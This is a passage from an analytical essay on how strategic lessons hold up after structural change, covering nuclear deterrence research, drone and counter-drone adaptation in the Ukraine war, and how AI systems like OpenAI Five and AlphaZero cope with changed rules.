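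Jervis predicted from this that nuclear-armed great powers would stay at peace with each other and have few crises. The status quo would be fairly easy to defend, and the outcomes of disputes would have little to do with who had more weapons, nuclear or conventional. Once retaliation was secure, further competition in nuclear arms would bring no real advantage.

But the competition went on. By the mid-1980s each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads, or close to it, and missiles accurate enough to target the other's missiles. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that states had good reasons to keep competing. A government can't be sure how much retaliation is enough to deter a particular enemy. Its own weapons may become vulnerable as the enemy's sensors and accuracy improve. It may also want nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion,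 which takes more than the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. On their account, states have to build a nuclear stalemate and can lose it again.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) examines the 1970s, when the two arsenals were roughly equal and the theory should have applied best. He finds American leaders who doubted that the stalemate would last. They sought more accurate missiles and better ways of tracking submarines, and used arms control negotiations partly to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

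Jervis knew about this behaviour, and had argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that officials who planned to fight and prevail misunderstood their situation. But a theory that treats all contrary behaviour as a mistake is little help in predicting what states will do, even if such behaviour can't disprove its account of what they should do. His defenders make a stronger case when they point out that decades of competition gave neither superpower an advantage it dared to use in a war. Lieber and Press can answer that the stalemate held partly because both sides kept working on it.

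Brodie's original claim holds up better in this dispute than Jervis's extension of it. Both camps agree that attacking a state is very dangerous if it can reliably retaliate. They disagree about how easily a state can secure that ability, a problem Brodie himself spent much of his chapter on. The expectation that rivals would lose interest in military advantage did not fit the Cold War.

The prediction about who prevails in disputes is harder to judge. Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority helps a state get its way in a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, reach the opposite conclusion and ask whether weapons that deter an enemy can also coerce one. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think the whole debate is misleading because it neglects strategic selection. A government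 that expects to lose a confrontation may concede before anyone issues a threat. The threats that enter the datasets would then be those aimed at unusually stubborn opponents, and nuclear weapons would look less effective than they are. Other kinds of selection could make them look more effective than they are.

A narrower version of the theory may do better. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes that nuclear-armed states may come to rely on deterrence for the security they once sought through conquest. That could help explain why some of them have withdrawn territorial claims and signed peace treaties. But others have started wars and annexed land, so having the bomb can't be the whole explanation.

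### Did the odds of war change?

If nuclear weapons prevent war, two states that both have them should fight each other less than other pairs do. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested this statistically and found that the odds of war dropped sharply when both states had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. He also found support for the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that two nuclear powers feel safe enough from all-out war to risk smaller clashes.

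In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) re-ran Rauchhaus's analysis using his data and code. They report that his results implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, a figure they traced to a computational error in an earlier account of the work (Bell and Miller 2013). Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear states, nor more likely to have small clashes once they accounted for the pair's history.

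A rough count shows why nobody should have believed the 2.7 million figure. If Israel is counted as a nuclear power from 1967 and India and Pakistan from 1998, pairs of nuclear-armed states had coexisted for a combined total of about 630 years by the end of 2000. Suppose comparable pairs without nuclear weapons fight once in every 1,000 years. A rate 2.7 million times lower would be one war in 2.7 billion years, and no method can estimate a rate that low from 630 years of data.

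The same count makes Bell and Miller's result less surprising. At one war per 1,000 years, these pairs would have fought 0.6 wars on average even if nuclear weapons had no effect. They fought one, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. But if the right comparison is with hostile great powers, which might fight once a century, we would expect about six wars, and the chance of seeing one or none would be just over 1%. The strength of the evidence for a nuclear peace therefore depends heavily on which countries are used for comparison. Bell and Miller reasonably point out that most nuclear powers are far apart and would find even a conventional war with each other very damaging. They also say that nuclear weapons may deter certain kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

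Their most distinctive finding was that nuclear-armed states have more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones, though not more wars. They thought this was because a new nuclear power takes an interest in more places and quarrels with states it had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* re-analyses their data and objects that they used every pair of states in the world and pooled the pairs as if they were alike. When differences between pairs are handled in other ways, the emboldening effect is no longer robust, and nuclear-armed states are less often the targets of conflict. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, had similarly found that in all international crises from 1945 to 2000, opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violence, though crises themselves were about as common as before.

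Some conflict between nuclear-armed states may have become indirect, with states fighting through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked this kind of conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. A dataset that records only direct clashes could show two rivals at peace while both were arming opposite sides in a civil war.

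### Arms races and alliances before and after 1945

Researchers can also test older lessons against evidence from before and after the arrival of nuclear weapons. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes between states in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics objected to his index of arms races and to his sample, which counted the two world wars as many separate disputes. Susan Sample addressed these objections in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* and found that the link between arming and escalation was positive and significant whichever measure or set of disputes she used. She also found that removing the controversial world war pairs made little difference.

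Sample later analyzed the periods separately and found that the link held before the Second World War but not after 1945. This looks like concept drift. It also fits Brodie's argument, because two states that can destroy each other have a reason to avoid war however fast they arm.

The later period is a weak test, however. Suppose there were 40 disputes between major powers after 1945, half of them during arms races, and that an arms race still doubled the risk that a dispute led to war, from 2% to 4%. We would expect 0.8 wars from the disputes during arms races and 0.4 from the rest, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect. The data may therefore show that war between major powers became rare without showing whether arms races still make it more likely. It is also unclear whether arms races caused the earlier wars, since states that expect to fight tend to arm.

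The evidence on alliances has a similar weakness. *Do Alliances Really Deter* (Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, 2015) used ten-year observations, recording whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year and how often it had conflicts before and after. It treated disputes and wars separately because, as Chicago Policy Review explains, a state that starts a dispute is not necessarily responsible if it grows into a war. This study is the source of the reversal described earlier, in which new alliances came with more disputes before 1945 and fewer afterwards.

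A before-and-after comparison can mislead if states choose when to sign a pact. A government might have had one dispute in the past five years, correctly expect four in the next five, and sign a pact that cuts them to two. The pact halves the expected number of disputes, but the comparison shows them doubling. Leeds and Johnson say their finding that defence pacts deter holds under many of the changes their critics made to the research design.

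The reversal after 1945 still needs an explanation even if the comparison is biased. Nuclear guarantees may have made alliances better deterrents, but states may also have started joining alliances for different reasons. Many Cold War members joined a standing bloc such as NATO and stayed for decades, while earlier governments more often signed pacts with a particular crisis in mind. If so, the old figures overstated how much trouble alliances caused, and part of the reversal came from changes in which states signed alliances and when.

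The causes of nuclear proliferation have also changed over time. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow found this by building statistical models of which states seek nuclear weapons on a moving window of years and testing each model on other periods. All of his cases come from the nuclear age, so a single break in 1945 can't explain the change.

### Which lessons failed

The table sorts some common pre-1945 lessons by how they have fared between states that can destroy each other.

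| Lesson from before 1945 | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defence that stops most attackers protects a city | Failed | One nuclear hit may be enough to destroy it |
| A rich country can lose the first battles and win by mobilising its industry | Failed for nuclear war | The industry might not outlast the first days |
| The winner of a great-power war can come out ahead | Failed | The loser can still retaliate |
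| Forces that an enemy can destroy by surprise invite attack | Survived | Secure retaliation depends on avoiding this |
| Rivals compete for military advantage at great expense | Survived | The superpowers did so throughout the Cold War |
| Weaker states sometimes attack stronger ones | Survived | Argentina seized the Falklands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 |
| Arms races make war more likely | Disputed | Too few wars between major powers since 1945 |
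| Alliances bring more disputes | Disputed | States choose when to sign |
| The stronger side gets its way in a crisis | Disputed | States choose when to threaten |

Nobody has tested the failed lessons in a nuclear war. Strategists rejected them by reasoning from what a bomb does to a city and modest assumptions about what governments want. The disputed lessons are the ones that researchers have tested statistically, often with large datasets. Strategists settled more by deduction than researchers did with data, mainly because the change was so large. Brodie could be wrong by a factor of five about the number of bombs needed and still reach the same conclusion. Strategists would have less room for error with a new technology whose effects were moderate.

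The surviving lessons are mostly about how governments behave when they fear each other, and not all of them hold as strongly as before. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counts only four cases in which a state's forces attacked a nuclear-armed power: the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, the Falklands and Kargil. It leaves out China's attack on American troops in Korea in 1950, presumably because that attack did not threaten American territory. Iran and Ukraine have since struck the territory of nuclear-armed states. None of these attacks has come close to an attempt to conquer a nuclear power.

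### What one case can show

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since, no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would still have been 46%. At 0.1% a year it would have been 93%. This record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, yet over a century a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of nuclear war and a 0.1% risk to less than 10%. The real risk was surely not constant, but even a constant annual risk of nearly 4% is barely inconsistent with what has happened.

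The record offers even less evidence about what caused the long peace. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller rejects the view, which he quotes from Luttwak among others, that the terror of nuclear weapons prevented another world war. He thinks the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' general satisfaction with their position would have been enough. He compares nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is worse, but people who are content with life won't try either.

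Brodie had in effect answered this in 1946. If the horror of modern war were enough to deter leaders, it should have done so in the 1930s, when he thought revulsion against war was deeper than in any earlier period. It failed because some leaders believed that aggression would bring them few losses. Jervis added, in a reply to Mueller, that leaders can persuade themselves they will win a conventional war quickly, but can hardly expect to escape the effects of a nuclear one. This position seems stronger, but it is an argument about how leaders think, and the absence of a third world war does not prove it. Letters, minutes and recordings from the crises are better evidence, because they can show whether fear of nuclear war changed particular decisions. Clausewitz's preference for one thoroughly analysed case over ten superficial ones makes sense here.

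India and Pakistan come closer to being a second case. They fought major wars in 1965 and 1971, but since their nuclear tests in 1998 they have gone through a series of crises and fought only one limited war, at Kargil. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war. But the two countries had also avoided one for the 27 years before the tests. Suspicion that both could build a bomb may explain why they avoided one in the later part of that period, but it can hardly explain why they did so in the 1970s.

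The Nautilus paper also describes India escalating its actions across the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025. Its leaders may have learned from each crisis that they had more room to use conventional force than they had assumed. That inference would be reasonable for the steps they had already taken, but they could learn little from it about the next one. Pakistan's reaction to a milder attack does not show the point at which it would use a nuclear weapon, and Pakistan may move that point in response.

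## The war in Ukraine: how quickly battlefield lessons go out of date

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, weapons and tactics have changed so quickly that observers can follow the changes as they happen. Ukrainian forces alone use thousands of drones a day, so soldiers soon find out when a method stops working. It is fair to say that lessons about radio frequencies and drone software now last only weeks. Many observers conclude the same about battlefield lessons in general, but this is much less true of lessons about how armies combine their weapons or the need to keep up with an enemy's production.

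### From the Bayraktar to interceptor drones

The Bayraktar TB2 is a large Turkish drone that carries guided munitions. In the first months of the war it helped Ukraine attack the Russian columns heading for Kyiv. By mid-2023, little more than a year later, better Russian air defences and jamming, along with the spread of cheaper drones, had largely pushed it out of front-line strikes, according to Averre in *The Future of Warfare Belongs to Old Drones With New Tricks*.

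*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank IFRI, traces what happened to smaller drones. In spring 2022 Ukrainian troops used Mavics, which are commercial quadcopters, to spot Russian columns 8–10 km away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers that drowned out the radio link between drone and pilot. By autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles can fly straight into a target, arrived in early 2023. Over that year jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices weighing 1–30 kg.

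Pilots also changed frequencies. Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, reports that FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front.

The next step was the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable behind it to carry the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine experimented with the idea from 2022 but struggled to produce the drones in quantity, and Russia began mass production in November 2024. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to steer. One of Molloy's interviewees says ordinary radio-controlled drones are still relevant, so jammers are still worth having. But jammers no longer protect against every drone, and both armies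 now rely more on physical barriers, guns and interceptor drones.

Long-range attack drones have gone through a similar cycle. Ukraine learned to detect Russia's Shaheds, which are based on an Iranian design, by their sound and to shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew them about 400 metres higher, out of the guns' reach, as the Latvian security expert Janis Kazocins recalls in CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). Russia also introduced faster, jet-powered versions. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped only 50–60% of these in early summer 2026. By December the Ukrainian General Staff claimed an interception rate of 77.4%. If both figures are right, the share getting through had roughly halved in about six months.

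The TB2 may be coming back. Its manufacturer has rebuilt it to carry 16 small attack drones, release them from a safer distance and relay their signals. The 2023 lesson that large, slow drones were finished may also turn out to be short-lived, although the new version is still unproven.

### Weeks or months?

Estimates of how long a design or tactic stays effective range from one week to six months. Some come from people who sell drones, such as Oleksiy Honcharuk, Ukraine's prime minister in 2019–20, who now chairs the naval drone maker UFORCE. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, collected another estimate from Ukrainian officials for *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS that draws partly on a visit in October 2025.

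| Who gives the estimate | Estimate | What it measures | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials, quoted by CSIS | One or two weeks | How long a new technique for deep strikes into Russia keeps working | Government at war |
| French parliamentary committee, quoted by CityNews | Six weeks on average | Time until the enemy develops a countermeasure | Legislators |
| Kazocins, quoted by CityNews | Six to eight weeks | Time until software or communications may stop working | Think tank |
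| Kostiuk and colleagues | Weeks | How soon tactical lessons can become outdated | Think tank, with NATO support |
| Honcharuk, quoted by Averre | Three to six months | Time until a particular drone is outdated | Chairs a drone maker |

The drone maker's chairman gives the longest estimate, so commercial interest does not obviously explain the shorter ones. But a firm that sells constant updates benefits from any claim that weapons go out of date quickly, whether in six weeks or six months.

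The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An enemy may develop a countermeasure to a weapon in six weeks and still need months to produce enough of it for a front of more than 1,000 km. Even then, the weapon may become less effective rather than useless. FPV drones have been in heavy use for more than three years, though their radios, software and guidance have changed many times.

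The sources are not fully independent either. Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed Honcharuk, for example, and visitors to Ukraine often talk to the same officials and drone units. People are also more likely to remember innovations that met a quick and clever response. A researcher could get a better estimate by choosing innovations without regard to what became of them, then recording when each one appeared, when its first countermeasure appeared, and when its success rate had halved.

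### Does the side that adapts faster win?

Honcharuk (2026) turns these observations into a theory in *Time Domain*, a paper for LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' think tank. He argues that armies compete for time as well as territory. A unit's innovation cycle is the time it takes to notice a problem in battle, analyse it, design and build a solution, train operators and use the solution in combat. The enemy's adaptation cycle is the time it needs to find a response. In his view, a side wins if its innovation cycle is shorter than the enemy's adaptation cycle.

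If a unit fields an innovation every six weeks and the enemy takes eight weeks to counter each one, the unit always has at least one that the enemy can't yet counter. If the unit takes 12 weeks and the enemy takes six, the unit has an advantage only half the time. Honcharuk reports that Ukraine has cut the time for introducing new systems from two years to 45 days. That is still slightly longer than the six weeks the French committee gives for a countermeasure, so on those figures the countermeasure would usually arrive just before the replacement.

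Honcharuk's condition doesn't determine who wins, because both sides can meet it at once. They would if each fielded something new every six weeks and needed eight weeks to counter the other's last idea. The condition also leaves out the size of each advantage and the number of weapons. Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones before Russia produced them in bulk, but Russia gained the early lead because it could make more of them. Honcharuk does want armies to measure how fast they scale up, but an army with far more factories may scale up faster even if its engineers have fewer ideas.

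His main evidence is the record of two Ukrainian units, the Nemesis brigade and Lasar's Group, which combine fighting, analysis, engineering and production. He credits them with destroying Russian equipment worth more than $3 billion and $12 billion respectively. He helped build Nemesis, and he chose both units because they had succeeded. Units that adapt slowly might have done as well with the same money and recruits. Success may also bring a unit more engineers and donations, which would help it adapt faster afterwards.

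For a fair test, researchers would pick units on both sides before anyone knew how they would perform. They would measure how long each unit took to respond to a new enemy method, a measure Honcharuk himself proposes. They would then check whether, among units with similar manpower, supplies and terrain, the faster ones later lost fewer soldiers or held more ground. If analysts instead judge which side adapts faster by looking at who is winning, no result could count against the theory.

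Ryan's visit provides a rough test of the theory at the level of whole armies. Ukrainian front-line leaders told him that Russia, which already led in strategic adaptation, had also moved slightly ahead in tactical adaptation and drone innovation. Russia had more soldiers too, yet it was still advancing slowly, and Ryan asks why it wasn't doing better. Its lead in tactics and drones may have been too small or too recent to matter, and Honcharuk could argue that Ukraine's years of faster innovation kept a stronger enemy from winning. That would support the plausible claim that fast adaptation helps, but the stronger claim that it decides wars needs better evidence.

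### Biddle's case for continuity

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that new technology has changed weapons much more than it has changed the results of fighting. Writing in Military Times about a year and a half into the war, he compared losses in Ukraine with those in the world wars.

Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with, but heavier losses in earlier wars led few people to conclude that tanks were obsolete. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 and 122% in 1944, which was possible only because it kept building more. The Soviet Union lost 109% and 80% in the same years. At Amiens in 1918, Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days.

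Biddle also estimated how many casualties artillery caused for every hundred rounds. The figure was about two in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine, where drones helped gunners find targets. He describes this as a nearly steady rise of about 0.05 a year since 1914. His figure for Ukraine assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties and relies on Ukraine's own estimate of Russian losses. If that estimate were twice the true number, the rate would be four, which would strengthen his case.

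His explanation is that armies adapt by jamming guided weapons, spreading out, digging in and hiding. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur guided shells from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

One weakness of the tank comparison, though, is that loss rates depend on how often armies risk their tanks as well as on how vulnerable the tanks are. An army that keeps its tanks 20 km behind the front because drones would destroy them will lose few of them. Losses per attack, or per kilometre gained, would be a better measure.

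Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, makes the opposite case in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He accepts that armies still need tanks and artillery but says this is beside the point. He argues that a military revolution happens when established ways of fighting stop producing the expected results. Large forces in Ukraine now suffer heavy losses before they reach the enemy, so attackers move in groups of a few soldiers. Controlling the sky at the height where jets fly no longer protects troops from drones a hundred metres above them.

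Biddle and Zagorodnyuk both point to armies spreading out. Biddle treats this as the kind of adaptation that has always limited the effect of new weapons, while Zagorodnyuk treats it as proof that the old way of attacking has failed. Biddle's evidence is more relevant to whether new weapons have made war far deadlier, and Zagorodnyuk's is more relevant to a general deciding how to attack.

Data since 2023 show that artillery no longer causes 85% of casualties, the share Biddle assumed. Kostiuk and colleagues say that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70–80% by 2025, and Molloy gives about 80%. The direction of the change is hard to doubt, but the exact shares are uncertain. Ryan warns that much of the data comes from drone units competing for resources, and Kostiuk and colleagues cite an interview with a drone platoon commander in the passage that gives their figure.

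Drones can cause a larger share of casualties without making war deadlier overall. Molloy reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If Russia suffered about 35,000 casualties a month, roughly what Ukraine claimed, and drones caused 80% of them, there were about 14 casualties per hundred drones. This is nearly twice Biddle's figure for artillery, though some of the drones were scouting or attacking vehicles. At that rate, most drones hurt nobody, as one would expect from Biddle's argument about countermeasures.

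The newer evidence favours Zagorodnyuk on how armies have to move and which weapons cause most of the deaths, but it doesn't show that the overall results of fighting have departed from past patterns.

Manufacturers also disagree about how much the war has changed the value of older weapons. According to Infostart, a Hungarian news site that summarised a Reuters report, the missile and drone company Fire Point called ground combat vehicles worthless, while military analysts said tanks would remain important. Townhall's *Drones Are Changing Warfare, but They Are Not Replacing Artillery* (2026), which argues for continuity, comes from a Ukrainian company that makes armoured vehicles and shells.

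### Which lessons last longer

Much of the disagreement about shelf life disappears once one separates drone settings from broader matters.

| Kind of lesson | Evidence on how long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Drone settings, such as frequencies and software | Weeks to a few months |
| Tactics | One or two weeks for some deep-strike techniques, at least eight months for infiltration by small groups |
| Combining different arms | The old method of massing forces failed in 2023; its replacement is too recent to judge |
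| Industrial endurance | No sign of expiry |
| Political aims | Russia's main aim has not changed since 2022 |

Russia's tactic of sending a few soldiers at a time to slip through gaps in the Ukrainian line has lasted at least eight months. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, described it in August 2025, and Zagorodnyuk still described small-group attacks as the Russian norm in April 2026. The tactic has probably lasted because no single device can defeat it. Closing the gaps would take more infantry than Ukraine has.

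RUSI's study also explains why the usual method of attack failed in Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Armies had learned to break through by surprise, concentrating armour, infantry and artillery at one point. In Ukraine, drones and other sensors detect such a force as it gathers. The defenders then use precise weapons to destroy key vehicles, such as those that clear mines, before they reach the front line, and cut off supplies to whatever gets through.

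A few of Ukraine's more successful units have been developing an alternative that takes five to ten days. They survey a sector, isolate it from supplies and supporting fire, and wear down the defenders. Then they pin the survivors in place, suppress their fire, assault the position and secure the ground. Tanks and unguided artillery are still important. Jamming during the assault interferes with the attackers' own drones, and they prefer to attack in bad weather, when drones work poorly, but artillery can still fire in both conditions. Suitably modified armour can survive 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones with repairable damage. The advice to combine different arms therefore still holds, but the advice to mass them quickly in one place does not, at least on this front.

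Industrial endurance mattered in both world wars and matters again. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence told Ryan that Russia was moving factories out of range of Ukrainian strikes, much as the Soviet Union moved its industry east in the Second World War. But the lesson about stockpiles has changed. A shell from 2022 is still useful, but Kazocins warns NATO countries against stockpiling Ukraine's best drones for a future war. They need the capacity to make whatever works when the war comes.

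*From Ukraine's Wartime Adaptation to Europe's Defence Readiness* (Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, 2026) traces Ukraine's ability to adapt to links between the state, the army, companies and volunteers that began to form after Russia's first invasion in 2014. Copying eight years of institutional change would take longer than copying a drone, which engineers may be able to do within weeks.

Political aims have been the most stable. Ryan says that Ukraine has tried several strategies and none has significantly changed Putin's determination to subjugate it. He also thinks Russian leaders fear the return of hundreds of thousands of veterans from an unwon war, because veterans contributed to unrest after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and several later wars. If he is right, a lesson more than a century old still affects Russian decisions.

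A war of less than five years can show that some lessons expire quickly and that others have survived so far, but it cannot show that a lesson lasts for decades.

### Retraining AI on combat data

Both armies now use AI, mostly for narrow tasks. Kostiuk and colleagues describe small computers that take over a drone's steering for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. The simplest ones follow a patch of contrast in the camera image and need no training data. More advanced ones use machine learning to distinguish types of object, and their makers can train them on battlefield footage. The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone can identify up to 64 types of military target. Other software searches drone video and satellite images for enemy vehicles.

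Little public information exists about how often these models need retraining. Honcharuk cites a report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, but that software also covers functions such as navigation and communications, so the report doesn't show that anyone retrains the recognition models at the same rate.

Whether a model needs retraining depends on what the enemy changes. A new jamming frequency does not affect a model that uses only pictures. If the enemy covers its tanks with metal cages, they will look different from the tanks in the training pictures, but the correct label is still "tank". This is covariate shift, and new labelled pictures should fix it. A convincing decoy causes concept drift, because a picture that used to mean a tank may now mean a dummy. More pictures from the same camera may not help, and the drone may need another sensor, such as one that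 detects heat.

Developers of battlefield AI at least get new cases quickly. If a model's hit rate fell from 70% to 50%, about 30 attacks would usually be enough to suggest that something was wrong. Honcharuk wants units to be able to fly 100 missions in a day, and a unit flying at that rate could notice the drop within hours. A scholar of major wars might wait a century for as many cases. Finding the cause would take longer, because wind, jamming or a faulty motor can also make a drone miss, and a lost drone may send back no video of its last seconds.

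This advantage applies only to tasks that soldiers repeat many times a day. A million drone videos could help a model recognise a tank under netting, but they provide evidence from only one war about when a government will negotiate.

### Would the lessons hold in another war?

Two conditions in Ukraine may not recur elsewhere. Neither side controls the air, and the front has moved slowly for most of the war. Kostiuk and colleagues say that small drones became so important partly because both air forces were weak, and that drones do not replace traditional air power. RUSI's study adds that Ukraine's methods suit tired units defending a long front, whereas NATO is preparing fresh forces to retake ground.

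Strong air power would probably help more against some drones than others. Aircraft can bomb drone factories and large launch sites, but two soldiers launching an FPV drone from a cellar are much harder to find. Zagorodnyuk points to the recent war with Iran, in which cheap long-range drones struck bases and infrastructure across the Middle East despite advanced American and allied defences. Those strikes are good evidence that long-range drones remain a threat even when one side has a much stronger air force, but not much evidence on whether short-range drones could stop that side's army from advancing.

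Geography matters just as much. Ryan leaves open whether anyone could saturate the Pacific with drones as both sides have saturated eastern Ukraine. Most fibre-optic drones fly 10–25 km, far enough to cover much of the zone behind a land front, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Naval drones and long-range attack drones could cross it, so lessons about them are more relevant there.

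Honcharuk argues that his theory, at least, applies widely. In Myanmar's civil war, which has no fixed front, resistance groups adopted drones while old doctrine and slow procurement held the army back. In the Red Sea, Yemen's Houthi movement kept changing its methods as Western navies responded. But Myanmar's army later acquired large numbers of drones and retook several towns in 2025. This supports the idea that an advantage in drones is temporary more than the idea that the side that adapts first will win.

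NATO can test some of its assumptions without waiting for another war. In June 2026, American and European troops in Estonia practised treating casualties at a field hospital, according to a Reuters report summarised by Infostart. The exercise assumed that NATO controlled the air. Planners could repeat it with small drones overhead and see how many casualties reached the hospital.

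## How AI systems cope when the rules or the world change

Researchers can train an AI system under one set of rules, change the rules, and measure how much skill it loses and how much practice it needs to recover. Nobody can run this experiment on armies in a real war. How much we can learn about strategy from such tests depends on how closely they match the conditions commanders work under. Most tests of AI give quick feedback under fixed rules, whereas commanders usually get slow feedback, face rules that keep changing, and may have learned from cases that predate a structural break.

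### A game that kept changing

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. Its publisher, Valve, regularly releases new versions with different characters, items and maps. From June 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, trained a neural network called OpenAI Five to play the game by having it play against current and older copies of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers kept training the same network through three major new versions of the game and many changes they made themselves.

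They called their method surgery and performed more than twenty operations in ten months. To let the network use a new piece of information, such as when a certain monster will reappear, the engineers add an input for it and set the weights that connect it to the rest of the network to zero. The enlarged network then plays exactly as the old one did, and further training moves the new weights away from zero if the information proves useful. Random starting weights would feed noise into the rest of the network and damage what it had already learned.

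When Valve changed the game, the old network sometimes played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly with more practice. Where they could, the engineers introduced a change in a small share of the practice games and slowly raised the share to 100%. They had learned this caution from "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead character immediately. A hand-written script controlled buyback until the engineers switched control to the network all at once. The network used buyback badly at first, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused it, and its overall skill fell significantly.

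OpenAI Five moved to its last new version only eight days before it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. But it was learning from about two million frames of play every two seconds, so those eight days gave it more than a century of games. The Ukrainian drone units that adapt within weeks have only a few thousand flights to learn from.

The old experience may also have held the network back. After the match, OpenAI trained a second network from scratch on the final version alone. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and the new network beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of their games. OpenAI Five had levelled off below what a fresh network could reach. Outdated habits are one possible reason, but OpenAI Five had also been trained through months of experiments with its design and training settings, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from old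 rules. Surgery still saved time, because Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again after each major change would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40.

Experience went out of date even when the rules didn't change. In experiments on the early part of training, learning slowed significantly when the games came from a version of the network about eight updates old, a delay of only a few minutes. This was partly because of the training method, which works best on games that the current network has just played. But the network also played against a copy of itself that kept improving, so a move that had worked an hour earlier might no longer work.

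OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those that its opponents abandoned, and 29 teams beat it at least once. Four days gave players little time to find a counter-strategy and teach it to each other, so this was a better test of how the system handles unusual opponents than of how it handles opponents who learn.

### Chess with one rule changed

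AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learns by playing against itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) used it to test how nine rule changes, made one at a time, would affect chess. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied the resulting games.

The researchers trained a new program from scratch for each set of rules instead of adapting one that had mastered ordinary chess, so the experiment can't show how well old skill transfers. It does show how much of what players know about chess would remain true under the new rules.

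The effects of changing the rules of chess were hard to predict by reasoning. Castling moves the king to safety. Without it, players might attack more because the opposing king is exposed, or less because their own king is exposed too. When AlphaZero played thousands of games without castling, fewer of them ended in draws. Brodie could deduce the main effects of the atomic bomb because they were so large, but a ban on castling is a much smaller change.

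Tomašev and colleagues also estimated each piece's value from how well each side's piece counts predicted the results of 10,000 fast games. The table gives some of these values in pawns.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
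| Pawns can advance two squares at any time | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

On these figures, giving up a rook for a knight and two pawns loses more than half a pawn in value in ordinary chess, but gains about 0.8 of a pawn if pawns can move sideways. A player who kept to the old values would turn down good trades.

However, the pieces ranked in the same order of value under all ten sets of rules. Most of the change came from pawns becoming stronger. When pawns could move sideways, a rook was still worth about 1.7 knights, compared with 1.8 in ordinary chess. This fits Clausewitz's view that old cases are a better guide to general questions than to specific ones.

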